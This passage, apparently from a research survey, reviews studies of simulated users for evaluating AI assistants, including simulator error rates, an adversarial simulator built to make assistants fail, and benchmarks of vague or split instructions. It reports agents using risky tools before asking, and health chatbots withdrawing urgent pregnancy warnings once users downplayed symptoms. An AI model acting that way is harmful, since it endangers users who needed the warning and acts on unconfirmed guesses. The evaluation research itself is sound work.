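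Part of the underestimate on hard tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A task that an assistant passes 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and being placed in the 0% group. Any later test of that task, even with the same simulator, will probably give a higher score. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

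The simulator also matched some people better than others. The researchers compared white Americans who said they mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who said they mostly speak African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Average error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
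| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated figure of 50% was almost exactly right for one group and about 11 points too high for another. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. A single curt persona will probably also reduce the error for some groups and increase it for others.

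The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with real customers and 40.0% of those with simulated ones. The real customers misunderstood things or did only part of what the task required.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging result in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. In each conversation, a person either worked on a maths problem with an AI tutor or wrote a document with an AI assistant, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants from the simulated conversations.

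With a plain prompt that included a reasoning step, the simulated ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the person being simulated raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles also shortened the simulator's tutoring messages from 89.5 words to 23.5. People's messages were 15.5 words. A simulated tutoring session cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

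In tutoring, the most useful profile described only how people interact, such as how thoroughly they answer, whether they ask for clarification and what feedback they give. Describing only their writing style had little effect on how well the ratings matched. For a simulated low-effort customer, the choice of which questions it answers properly is therefore likely to matter more than typos.

The correlations overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. First, a model wrote each profile from the same conversation the simulator then had to imitate, and a company testing a new assistant does not have such a conversation yet. Second, in document writing, people rated all the assistants similarly except for two small Phi-3 models, so much of the correlation there may come from telling those two apart from the rest. Still, a perfect match would be unreasonable to expect, because two people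 who took the same maths problem to the same assistant gave different ratings 85% of the time.

These results don't contradict *Lost in Simulation*, because the two studies measured different things. Dou and colleagues measured whether assistants that people rated highly also did well with simulated users. In the shop study, people used only one assistant, so it measures the level of a score and can't show whether a simulator would rank several assistants correctly. InterviewPlayground, the simulated interviewees described earlier, also ranked AI interviewers well but got the level of some ratings wrong.

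Lee and colleagues also found that less realistic simulators judged assistants nearly as well as more realistic ones. In 22 comparisons where people clearly preferred one kind of assistant to another, KNOWSIM agreed with people on 17, the simulator with a profile on 16, and the two simplest on 15 and 14. All four did equally well on professional questions and differed only on maths, where the simplest simulators had quit after three turns. This fits the idea that leaving early distorts rankings, but with so few comparisons the differences could easily be due to chance.

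A simulator that matches ordinary users may still rank assistants incorrectly for low-effort ones. For example, one assistant might search well and ask nothing, while another searches slightly worse but asks about roaming. The first does better with customers who state everything at once but worse with those who don't. A simulator could match the ratings of a mostly talkative group of participants and still rank these two assistants in the wrong order for low-effort users.

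It is also unclear which human judgement a simulator should reproduce. Of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people judged 70.6% successful. Some of those checks may be too strict. But the phone customer who said "ok" to Basic would also report success, so the customer's opinion can't replace the hidden goal.

### Which low-effort behaviours researchers have checked

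The comparisons with people cover some low-effort behaviours well and others not at all.

| Behaviour | Compared with people? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short messages | Yes, in several studies | Default simulators write far too much, but length limits, profiles and evolved personas bring them close |
| Typos and sentence fragments | Yes | Most prompted models make too few, and profiles don't fully fix this |
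| Giving facts a few at a time | Yes | Default simulators give too much too soon, and prompts help only partly |
| Brushing off an offer | Yes, in one matchmaking service | Default simulators resist too little, and permission to refuse corrects much of it on average |
| Accepting a mistaken claim | Partly, in WildChat | GPT-6 Luna objects about twice as often as people |
| Leaving unsatisfied | Barely | Studies compare how long conversations last, but seldom why they end |
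| "idk" or "just guess" in reply to a question | No | – |
| Answering one of several bundled questions | No | – |
| Trying less after a bad answer | No direct test | Tennenholtz and colleagues' shoppers became frustrated at realistic rates, but nobody checked whether they also gave shorter or vaguer answers |

The phone-plan test relies most on behaviours that researchers haven't compared with those of real users. For example, when a simulated user answers three questions with "Under 30", the reply is both brief and incomplete. Researchers have compared simulated and real users on brevity, but not on partial answers.

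The people in these studies are also more diligent than many real users. For the shop and airline comparison, a model graded every participant, partly on whether they had followed the instructions "with reasonable effort", and the researchers kept only those who passed. The grader rejected 15 of the 51 conversations sampled to check it. Liu and colleagues kept only conversations in which the user had spent at least four turns on one task, and they forced simulated users to stay that long too. Lee and colleagues kept only people who completed all three of their sessions. These are sensible ways to remove careless participants, but they also remove the people a low-effort simulator is supposed to copy.

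## Telling assistant failures from simulator failures

A score of 0 with a low-effort customer doesn't show whether the assistant or the simulator failed. The simulated customer may have forgotten its goal, contradicted itself, permanently refused to give a fact the assistant needed, or run out of turns before giving it. A perfect assistant would also have scored 0 in those conversations. The table lists some ways the phone-plan conversation can end without Traveller on the account.

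| What happened | Whose fault it is |
|---|---|
| The assistant never raised travel, offered Basic, and the customer typed "ok" | Assistant |
| The customer typed "idk" about roaming, and the assistant dropped the subject | Assistant |
| The assistant asked about roaming in three different ways, and the customer typed "just guess" each time | Simulator, or the prompt that allowed this |
| The customer turned Traveller down because it "never goes abroad" | Simulator |
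| The customer forgot the contract requirement and chose Annual | Simulator |
| The assistant asked good questions, but the conversation hit the turn limit | Test designer |

### How often simulated users go wrong

Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *PIPA*, read 50 τ-bench airline conversations and compared everything the simulated customer wrote with its instructions. GPT-4o, which played the customer, had departed from them in 11 conversations (22%). The errors fell into four patterns:

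- No follow-up: the customer asked for particular seats, the assistant ignored the request, and the customer confirmed the booking without mentioning seats again.
- Contradiction: a customer whose instructions said it didn't remember its reservation number started inventing numbers when the assistant insisted.
- Missing details: the customer never asked for an extra carry-on bag, even when the assistant asked if it needed anything else.
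- Misinterpretation: the customer didn't realise that the name in its instructions was also its user ID.

These errors didn't always make the assistant fail. With only 50 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be between 13% and 35%. The forgotten seats are hard to judge in a low-effort test, because a tired person might well let them go. The test designer has to decide in advance which lapses the simulated customer is allowed.

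Other estimates vary widely. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% (12% critical) for simulated customers on τ-bench's shop tasks and 16% (6% critical) on their own telecoms tasks. They credit the lower rate to a mock phone with program-controlled settings, which leaves the customer less to make up. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later test in the same family, defines a critical error as one that can defeat even a correct assistant, such as an invented verification detail. Its annotators found one in only 4 of 194 conversations. Reviewers of *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, judged 4 of 312 simulated replies wrong, but the chance of at least one wrong reply is higher over a long conversation.

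Tests with low-effort users are probably at the worse end of these ranges because the conversations run longer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of errors on τ-bench, found that simulated users typically drift from their instructions late in a conversation.

The choice of simulator can greatly change the assistant's score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Success fell by 51.5 points on average when the customer abandoned its goal, accepted an inadequate result or left too soon. The customer's most common error, giving facts before the assistant asked, lowered success by only 4.3 points. But it made the assistant's work easier, since successful conversations with this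 error had about one fewer tool call. The customer violated its instructions at least once in 24.4% of successful conversations, so a tester who reads only the failed ones will miss many simulator errors.

### Assistants that help the simulator remember

A simulator can also make more mistakes with one assistant than with another. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers travel-booking instructions of about 929 words, with fallbacks such as taking a taxi if every train was full. A script decided which bookings succeeded. The assistant passed on the wrong details in fewer than 0.4% of cases, so nearly every failure came from the simulator.

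The same simulator completed 62.8% of these tasks when the assistant named only the task that had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when it repeated the details of each attempt. The repeated details gave the simulator a record of what it had tried. In one case, the simulated customer gave up on taxis after trying three of the five car models on its list, but when the assistant repeated the details, it reached the fourth, which was available.

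Reminders like these also help real customers, so the wordier assistant deserves some of its advantage. To reduce the rest, Teja and colleagues had the simulator record what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. Average success across five reply styles rose from 80.0% to 93.5%, and the standard deviation between styles fell from 12.4 points to 2.0. For the smallest model they tried, however, the record lowered success from 25.2% to 16.8%. A phone-plan goal has four facts rather than 929 words, so the problem should be smaller there.

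### When two conditions test different people

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still make a comparison between assistants misleading. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) note that a persona prompt leaves most of a person unspecified. The language model fills in the rest to fit the conversation, including what the assistant says. Suppose the persona is a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. If the coach uses technical language, the model may play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone who rarely exercises. If the one who rarely exercises is happier with his coach, that coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

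In an experiment with people, a participant's past is fixed before they meet either coach. In a simulation, the average result under condition a is

average(a) = Σ (result for person x under a) × P(x | a, persona)

The sum covers every kind of person x that fits the persona. In a real randomised experiment, the last term would be P(x | persona), which is the same in both conditions.

Suppose two equally good phone assistants each succeed with 80% of frequent travellers and 40% of people who rarely travel. If the first assistant's wording leads the model simulating the user to play a frequent traveller 70% of the time, and the second's does so 30% of the time, the first scores 68% and the second 52% only because they faced different mixes of users.

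The same thing could happen when a designer adds "write very little" to a persona prompt. The model may also start to play someone younger, angrier or less interested in phone plans. This extrapolates from Lin and colleagues' result, since they changed what the simulated people saw, not how their personas told them to write.

They detect the problem with negative control outcomes, questions whose answers the test condition can't affect. For the phone customer, one could be how many trips abroad they took last year. The tester asks it in both conditions and computes the total variation distance:

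TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer z in condition 1) − P(answer z in condition 2)|

If 20% of simulated customers answer "none", 50% answer "one or two" and 30% answer "more" in one condition, and the shares are 50%, 40% and 10% in the other, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3. Groups with identical distributions would have a distance of 0, but small samples from them usually produce a higher value.

Lin and colleagues tried this with six models, usually with 100 personas and 30 runs of each. In one setting, simulated people read a leading statement before a political survey question. In the others, they talked to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. For most models, answers about things like race, citizenship and party then differed noticeably between the two conditions. The two weakest models showed almost no drift when discussing films, which Lin and colleagues attribute to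 their making fewer inferences. But one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted most in the survey, so a tester can't avoid drift simply by picking a weak model.

The remedy is to fix more of the person in advance:

1. Run both conditions and ask the simulated people about another trait.
2. Pool the answers from the two conditions and pick one at random for each persona.
3. Write it into that persona in both conditions and run them again.
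4. Repeat until the control answers are similar enough.

In the survey, the distance fell as personas became more detailed, though for several models it first rose with generic facts such as region, income and education, then fell with questions tied to the topic. In the conversations, some models improved clearly, but GPT-OSS-20B barely did. The measured effect of the leading statement or the assistant's bias also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted it. The settled figure may still be wrong for real people.

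For the phone test, a fact about the customer's travel habits is more useful than their age and education. The designer should add only a few such facts and have the customer mention them only when asked.

### Which conversations count

Testers often discard conversations in which the simulator failed. The most explicit rules for this come from Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*. Their simulator, StressSim, searches for customers who make an assistant fail while still wanting the same thing. It rewrites the customer's tactics over about 20 trial conversations per task and keeps the versions with the best score:

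score = −(share of subtasks the assistant completed) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

A valid conversation can't score below −1 and an invalid one can't score above −5, so the search gains nothing from a customer who simply refuses to give an order number. A conversation is valid if it meets two conditions, both of which language models judge:

- The user states, confirms or agrees to every fact the task needs before the assistant supplies it.
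- The user sounds natural, doesn't contradict itself, lets the task progress, doesn't repeat itself excessively and keeps pursuing its goal.

The final scores count only valid conversations, and each task was retried up to 15 times until it had five. On τ-bench's shop tasks, replacing an ordinary simulated customer with StressSim lowered the chance that four runs all succeed from 32.0% to 10.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 29.6% to 11.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. StressSim's conversations were valid on the first attempt at least as often as the ordinary customer's.

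Two people labelled 100 conversations. Their agreement with the automated judge, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.68 and 0.84 on overall validity. On whether the user had conveyed every fact, it was lower, at 0.34 and 0.74, and their agreement with each other was 0.53.

It can be hard to tell whether the assistant or the simulator caused a failure. In one published example, a customer simulated by StressSim booked a restaurant for Sunday, then tried to ask about a train by typing "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The assistant moved the restaurant booking to Monday. It should have checked before changing a confirmed booking, but the customer hadn't mentioned a train. The part of StressSim that writes the messages sees only a short plan for the next message, not the conversation, which may be why it left out the word "train".

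With a low-effort customer, the rule about facts has the same drawback as Shim and colleagues' check, which reran any conversation in which the customer left out a fact. Suppose an assistant asks the phone customer about travel in 40% of conversations and always finds Traveller when it does. In the other 60%, the customer says "ok" to Basic and never mentions roaming. The rule would discard those conversations as invalid, and the assistant would score 100% instead of 40%. A conversation should count if the assistant never asked about the missing fact.

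Discarding every failure the user caused also removes some that a low-effort test is meant to measure. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) rescored τ²-Bench conversations after removing failures that they attributed to the user or the test environment. With real people as the customers, success rose from 61% to 75%, which implies that these causes accounted for nearly half of the failures. A tester should therefore discard only failures caused by the user departing from the instructions given to the customer.

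### Which checks catch which faults

Automated checks of user simulators can miss faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tests this by planting ten faults in a simulator that replays real sessions in which people had AI agents build things like apps and games. For each fault, the researchers ran the sessions with and without it, and counted it as caught by a set of checks if any measure in the set reliably gave the faulty version a lower score. The checks from SimulatorArena and from SWE-Together, a test of coding agents, each caught six faults, those from the simulation toolkit VISTA caught five, and the researchers' own caught all ten.

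| Planted fault | Caught by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| The user pursues a different goal | New checks, VISTA | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| The user's profile loses its requirements | New checks, SWE-Together | SimulatorArena, VISTA |
| The user favours one assistant | New checks, by comparing the ranking of assistants with one from real users | All three older sets |
| The user accepts broken work | New checks, by comparing the mix of things users do, such as reporting bugs | The older sets' combined scores, which were higher with the fault |
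| The user leaves early | SWE-Together, and the new check on requirements | The new statistics on behaviour |

The normal simulator wrote more messages than real people did, so ending its sessions early made them look more realistic. The statistics therefore missed the early exits.

The perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the checks that caught them. The checks are also much better at judging a simulator as a whole than at telling which individual conversations are sound. At a threshold that let through 5% of conversations with the faults affecting individual users, the best measure kept only 10% of sound simulated conversations.

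The last two rows of the table are a particular problem for low-effort testing, because the customer who says "ok" to Basic also accepts a bad result and leaves early. In one of the study's unplanned examples, a simulated user whose profile required an 8K image noticed that the image was only 1920×1080 and decided that was good enough for WhatsApp. The real user never gave up the requirement, but many people would. In a test with a fixed correct answer, the instructions have to say whether the customer may settle for less, and the check should compare the customer's behavior with those instructions.

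### A sound comparison

The following design for the phone-plan test deals with each of these problems.

The cooperative and low-effort customers get the same goal, catalogue and scorer. They also share any trait that could affect the result, such as how often they travel, and a negative control question checks for drift.

The low-effort customer must eventually give the same facts as a more cooperative one would. It may deflect a question about a fact once, but must answer the next direct question about it truthfully. A program records which facts the assistant has asked for and received. The turn limit must be long enough for a slow customer to give them all, as the earlier calculation showed.

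A scripted assistant can provide a reference score. It asks one plain question per fact, repeats any question the customer deflects, and then offers the matching plan. If it fails, the simulator or the turn limit is at fault. Given what Teja and colleagues found, the tester should try several wordings of the script's replies. In this invented example, the real assistant loses 30 points with the low-effort customer and the script loses 13, so the simulator or the turn limit accounts for 13 of the 30.

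| Assistant | Cooperative customer | Low-effort customer |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 98% | 85% |
| Assistant under test | 90% | 60% |

That leaves roughly 17 points to explain by how the assistant handles low effort. As a second point of comparison, Barres and colleagues had the assistant do the whole job alone, including the steps on the customer's phone. Success dropped by about 20% when the assistant had to guide a simulated customer instead.

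When success rates are near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two assistants is about 14 percentage points for 100 independent conversations per assistant and about 7 for 400. Repeating a task adds less information than running a new one, so a test that runs ten tasks 40 times each is less precise than one with 400 independent conversations.

A reviewer who doesn't know which assistant is which should read a random sample of successful and failed conversations alongside the customer's instructions. If they read 60 conversations and find no critical simulator errors, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. A language model can do a first pass. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives a model judge the customer's instructions and the full conversation, and the judge records who made each error, in which turn, and how serious it was. But Kim and colleagues found that a model judge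 missed many of the simulator errors that people caught. The tester should also report how many conversations they discarded for each assistant, and the scores with and without them, because a simulator that fails more often with one assistant can change which assistant scores higher.

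## How assistants perform when users give little

Incomplete messages, impatient customers and trained user models all lowered most assistants' scores in earlier tests, but the scores alone don't show what the assistants did wrong. Much of the later work on that question builds on *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which kept each task the same and changed only how many messages the user took to explain it.

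### One instruction in several pieces

Laban and colleagues adapted existing test questions that have complete instructions, preparing 90 to 120 for each of six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to other software, school maths, table captions and summaries. A language model split each instruction into pieces with one fact each, and the researchers reviewed every set by hand. One maths problem gives the price of a house, the cost of repairs and the rise in value, and the assistant has to work out the profit. In the split version, the user first says that a friend sold his home and asks how much he made, then gives the numbers one message at a time.

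GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece of information per turn. It picks the piece that best fits the assistant's last message, so a question about repairs gets the repair cost. The conversation continues until the assistant answers correctly or no pieces remain. An assistant that asks nothing still receives every fact, unlike one serving the phone customer who takes Basic and leaves. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant can combine facts that arrive separately, but not whether it can get them from a user who doesn't volunteer them.

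The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each version of each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, with split instructions than with complete ones. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

The wording of the pieces explains little of the drop in score. When the user sent all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score. The scoring even favoured the split version, because an assistant got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation but had only one attempt with complete instructions.

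The number of pieces also mattered less than one might expect. Laban and colleagues took 31 of the more complex instructions and split each into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse even with only two. An assistant could therefore do nearly as badly with a phone customer who mentions everything except roaming in the first message as with one who needs four messages.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

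Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. For each instruction, they take a model's ten scores and calculate:

ability = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Ability is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions lowered ability by about 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. With split instructions, good and bad runs on the same task were about 50 points apart.

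An assistant that has lost ability might solve six tasks out of ten every time and never solve the other four. One that has lost reliability might solve nine of the ten, each in only six or seven runs out of ten. Both average about 60%, but only the unreliable assistant can succeed when a failed task is retried, and it often does.

The two measures make the contrast look sharper than it is. In four of the six kinds of task, an answer scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that solves such a task in eight runs out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, and so does a model that solves it in two. A fall from ten successes to two therefore counts entirely as lost reliability, while a fall from eight to two changes neither percentile. The average score is a safer measure of how much users lose, though the percentiles show that the models could still solve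 most of the tasks some of the time.

### Guesses that stay in the conversation

Laban and colleagues trace much of the loss to assistants that answer too soon and then build on that answer. In the phone-plan chat, it could happen like this:

1. The customer writes "need a cheaper phone plan". The assistant recommends Annual and explains at length why it suits them.
2. The customer writes "no contract". The assistant replaces Annual with Basic but keeps its unstated assumption that the customer never travels.
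3. The customer mentions going abroad. The assistant keeps Basic and adds a paragraph about buying local SIM cards, although Traveller was in the catalogue from the start.

To test this, the researchers grouped the maths and Python conversations by when the assistant first attempted a full answer. They couldn't make this comparison for the other tasks because assistants almost always attempted those immediately.

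| First full answer came in this part of the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

The pattern held for most of the 15 models, but it doesn't prove that waiting causes success. An assistant may answer early because a problem looks simpler than it is. Part of the pattern may also come from how the researchers counted turns, since a correct answer ends the conversation and a successful first attempt is therefore also the last turn.

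Other evidence supports this explanation. On four kinds of task, the final answers in split conversations were 20–300% longer than answers to complete instructions, which suggests that assistants kept adding to old answers instead of starting over. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Performance fell about as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others. The reasoning models' replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

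### What newer models do

These models date from 2025 or earlier. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, several of them from 2026, on 414 of the same split instructions, covering four of the six kinds of task. The prompt for its simulated user describes the user as "inherently lazy" and in a hurry, and instructs it to give minimal information. Reviewers read 2,345 of the simulated user's messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey a fact did so properly.

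Average accuracy was 91.7% with complete instructions and 55.4% with split ones, a proportional fall of about 40%. This is almost the same as the previous fall, but the two aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues marked only the assistant's last answer, which is stricter, and their eight models include small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. The results for three newer models show how much accuracy depends on the task. Each cell gives accuracy (%) with complete instructions, then with split ones.

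| Assistant | Python functions | Maths | Database queries | Software calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

On Python functions, the problem has nearly disappeared for two of the three assistants. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in coding assistants explains this. That is plausible, since developers now train models heavily on long coding conversations.

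On the database tasks, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43%, although they differ a lot in strength. This suggests a shared cause, perhaps that the models reply only to the latest message when scoring requires the whole answer again. On software calls, training raised Gemma 4's score from 40% to 83%, so the facts it needed must have been in the conversation.

Chen and colleagues also had the user consider a change. In one version, the user proposes changing a fact and then accepts the change. In another, the user proposes the same change but rejects it, so the task stays the same. In a third, the user asks two questions about the fact without changing anything. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points after an accepted change, 8.1 points after a rejected one and 4.4 points after the questions, compared with plain split instructions.

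When an assistant got a task wrong only after the user suggested a change and then rejected it, its reply contained the rejected detail 59.6% of the time. In one case, a worker earns $0.80 per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna calculated with $0.90 even though the user had suggested that figure and then dropped it. Accuracy fell further as rejected changes accumulated. After four of them, it was 20.8 points lower on average for the four models in the main analysis, compared with 8.1 points lower after four rounds of harmless questions.

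A low-effort phone customer would rarely propose changes and then reject them, but would often say "no" to the assistant's offers. Those rejected offers would stay in the conversation much as the customer's own rejected proposals would. This is an extrapolation, because Chen and colleagues didn't test offers from the assistant.

### Whether a question is worth asking

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, which, unlike these two experiments, scores how well an assistant asks questions. Each task starts with a request that has several possible meanings, one of which the simulated user has in mind. The assistant may ask up to five questions in its own words before answering. A program checks whether each question narrows down the possible meanings by matching it to a list of differences between them.

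reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the assistant settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. Cost rises with the amount of text the assistant writes. Penalties apply when it asks something irrelevant, keeps asking after the meaning is clear, or never commits to an answer. Regret is the difference between the reward of a reference strategy and the assistant's reward. To make easy and hard tasks comparable, Ta and colleagues divide it by what good questions could have gained:

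normalised regret = (reference − assistant) / (reference − immediate answer)

If the reference strategy scores 0.9 on the phone task, an immediate guess scores 0.3 and the assistant scores 0.6, the assistant's normalised regret is (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the assistant matched the reference, and 1 means that it did no better than an immediate guess.

With cooperative users, GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 questions on average, found the right meaning 79% of the time and earned a reward of 0.66. K2Think V2 was right almost as often (74%), but it asked about four questions and wrote so much that its reward was −4.24. K2-V2 asked almost no questions and was right only 39% of the time.

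Ta and colleagues then made the user vague or contradictory, but tried this with only two assistants.

| Assistant | User | Right meaning | Questions | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 67.1% | 1.98 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
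| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 77.4% | 2.03 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 76.9% | 2.47 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

With the vague user, Llama 4 Maverick asked more questions and was right as often as before. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked nearly twice as many questions but still got worse results, almost no better than if it had guessed immediately. About 30% of its lost reward came from wrong answers, more than half from the extra text, and the rest from penalties. Some of those penalties weren't the assistant's fault, because the rules also deduct points when the user's reply is uncertain.

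RegretBench also includes a product-search test, the closest of these to choosing a phone plan. None of the three assistants tested clearly did better than answering immediately. Normalised regret was 0.99 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.07 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

This formula penalizes the assistant for the words it uses but not for the work a question makes for the user, such as looking up their monthly data use.

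### Agents that act before they ask

An agent can do damage by guessing, since it may change a file or an account before the user notices. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could solve and introduced one of four faults into each request. Some tasks involve an operating system or database that the agent can inspect, and others involve outside services that it can only call.

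The table covers the operating-system and database tasks and averages six of the seven models. It leaves out GPT-5.2 because Bao and colleagues give two different baselines for it. The six models succeeded 83% of the time with the original requests. The phone examples are invented.

| Fault | Example from a phone customer | Success when the agent couldn't ask | Success when it could |
|---|---|---|---|
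| Unclear goal | "sort my phone out" | 47% | 57% |
| False assumption | "end my annual contract", from someone without one | 49% | 58% |
| Missing detail | "change my plan" | 40% | 59% |
| Ambiguous wording | "the 20 gb one", when two plans have 20 GB | 45% | 60% |

The fall from 83% to between 40% and 49% mostly shows how much the missing information matters, since these agents had no way to get it. In the last column, asking helped most when a detail was missing, where the agent only has to notice the gap and request the value. It helped less with a false assumption, perhaps because nothing in the request looks incomplete. Even when they could ask questions, the agents recovered less than half of the lost success in every row.

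Agents also often used risky tools without first asking for clarification. Bao and colleagues found that agents asked before using a risky tool, or avoided it, in about 60% of tasks with an unclear goal, but in only about 29% of those with a false assumption or a missing detail.

On tasks that used outside services, letting assistants ask questions about ambiguous requests lowered success by about 25 points on average. Bao and colleagues found that some assistants stopped writing their service calls in the required format once they switched to conversation. Others mistook a technical error for an unclear request and gave up. An assistant that checks with the user more often therefore still needs to be tested on whether it completes the task.

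Bao and colleagues also varied the user's personality. Success averaged 70% with hurried users, 70% with vague ones who go by feeling, 67% with precise ones and 65% with those who defer to the agent, but only 57% with "avoidant" users, who resist giving details. Haste and vagueness alone did little harm. Withholding details did more, as one would expect, since a short message can still contain what the agent needs. However, the simulated users knew their goal and had instructions to steer the agent towards it, so hurried real customers may be harder to help.

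### Vague bug reports

*UserSWE* tests eleven coding agents on 72 sets of bugs. Its simulated users may describe a bug clearly ("Exported dates are one day early") or vaguely ("The export looks off"), and they may suggest a cause, rightly or wrongly. About 24% of the 13,530 real coding sessions used to build the simulator opened with a vague symptom. The simulated user's style changes from turn to turn, following the patterns in those sessions.

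After every turn, a program runs tests on the code, and the user's next message points to something that still fails. This user is vague but diligent, and never says "ok" to broken code. The score rewards quick fixes:

score = (K + 1 − k) / K if all tests pass, otherwise 0

K is the number of turns allowed and k is the number used. With five turns allowed, a fix on the first turn scores 1 and a fix on the third scores 0.6. A turn in which the agent edits nothing, such as when it only asks a question, counts as half a turn, so a question lowers the score less than a failed repair.

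The researchers ran four agents on the 50 tasks with a single bug. In one version the user was always clear and right about the bug's cause, and in the other the user's style varied. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.688 with the ideal user and 0.668 with the varying one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.628 and 0.562, and GPT-6 Astra 0.656 and 0.580. Kimi K3 did better with the varying user, rising from 0.428 to 0.470. These differences are small for 50 tasks and far smaller than the losses on split instructions, probably because an agent can read and run the code but can't look up whether a phone customer travels.

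Across all 72 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.268 higher on tasks that opened with a clear symptom than on those that opened with a vague one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.088 lower on the tasks with clear openings. Clear and vague openings came with different bugs, so neither difference measures the effect of vagueness alone. But every agent faced the same bugs, so Claude Fable 5.1 seems to depend more on a clear opening than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does.

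The best agent depends on how patient the user is. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed 31.9% of tasks in one turn, more than any other agent. Claude Opus 5 led after two turns with 56.9%. GPT-6 Astra fixed only 12.5% in one turn but led after eight with 81.9%. A company whose users give up after two turns may want a different agent from one whose users stay for eight, although many of these gaps are small enough to be chance.

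### Warnings that chatbots withdrew

Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in *SIM-UT*. One supports teachers and parents of children with hearing problems in South Africa, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one checks whether people in India can safely join a breathing exercise programme. Local experts helped write the simulated users, who mix languages, misspell words and mention symptoms a few at a time.

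The chatbots usually recognised an emergency, but they often withdrew the warning when the user played the symptom down without adding any medical information. Two Kenyan tests involved pregnancy symptoms that need urgent care. In one, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. After the chatbot warned her, she said she had felt a few small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replied that a couple of small movements "can be normal" and dropped the matter. In the other, the chatbot accepted that bleeding at 18 weeks was probably fine because it had stopped.

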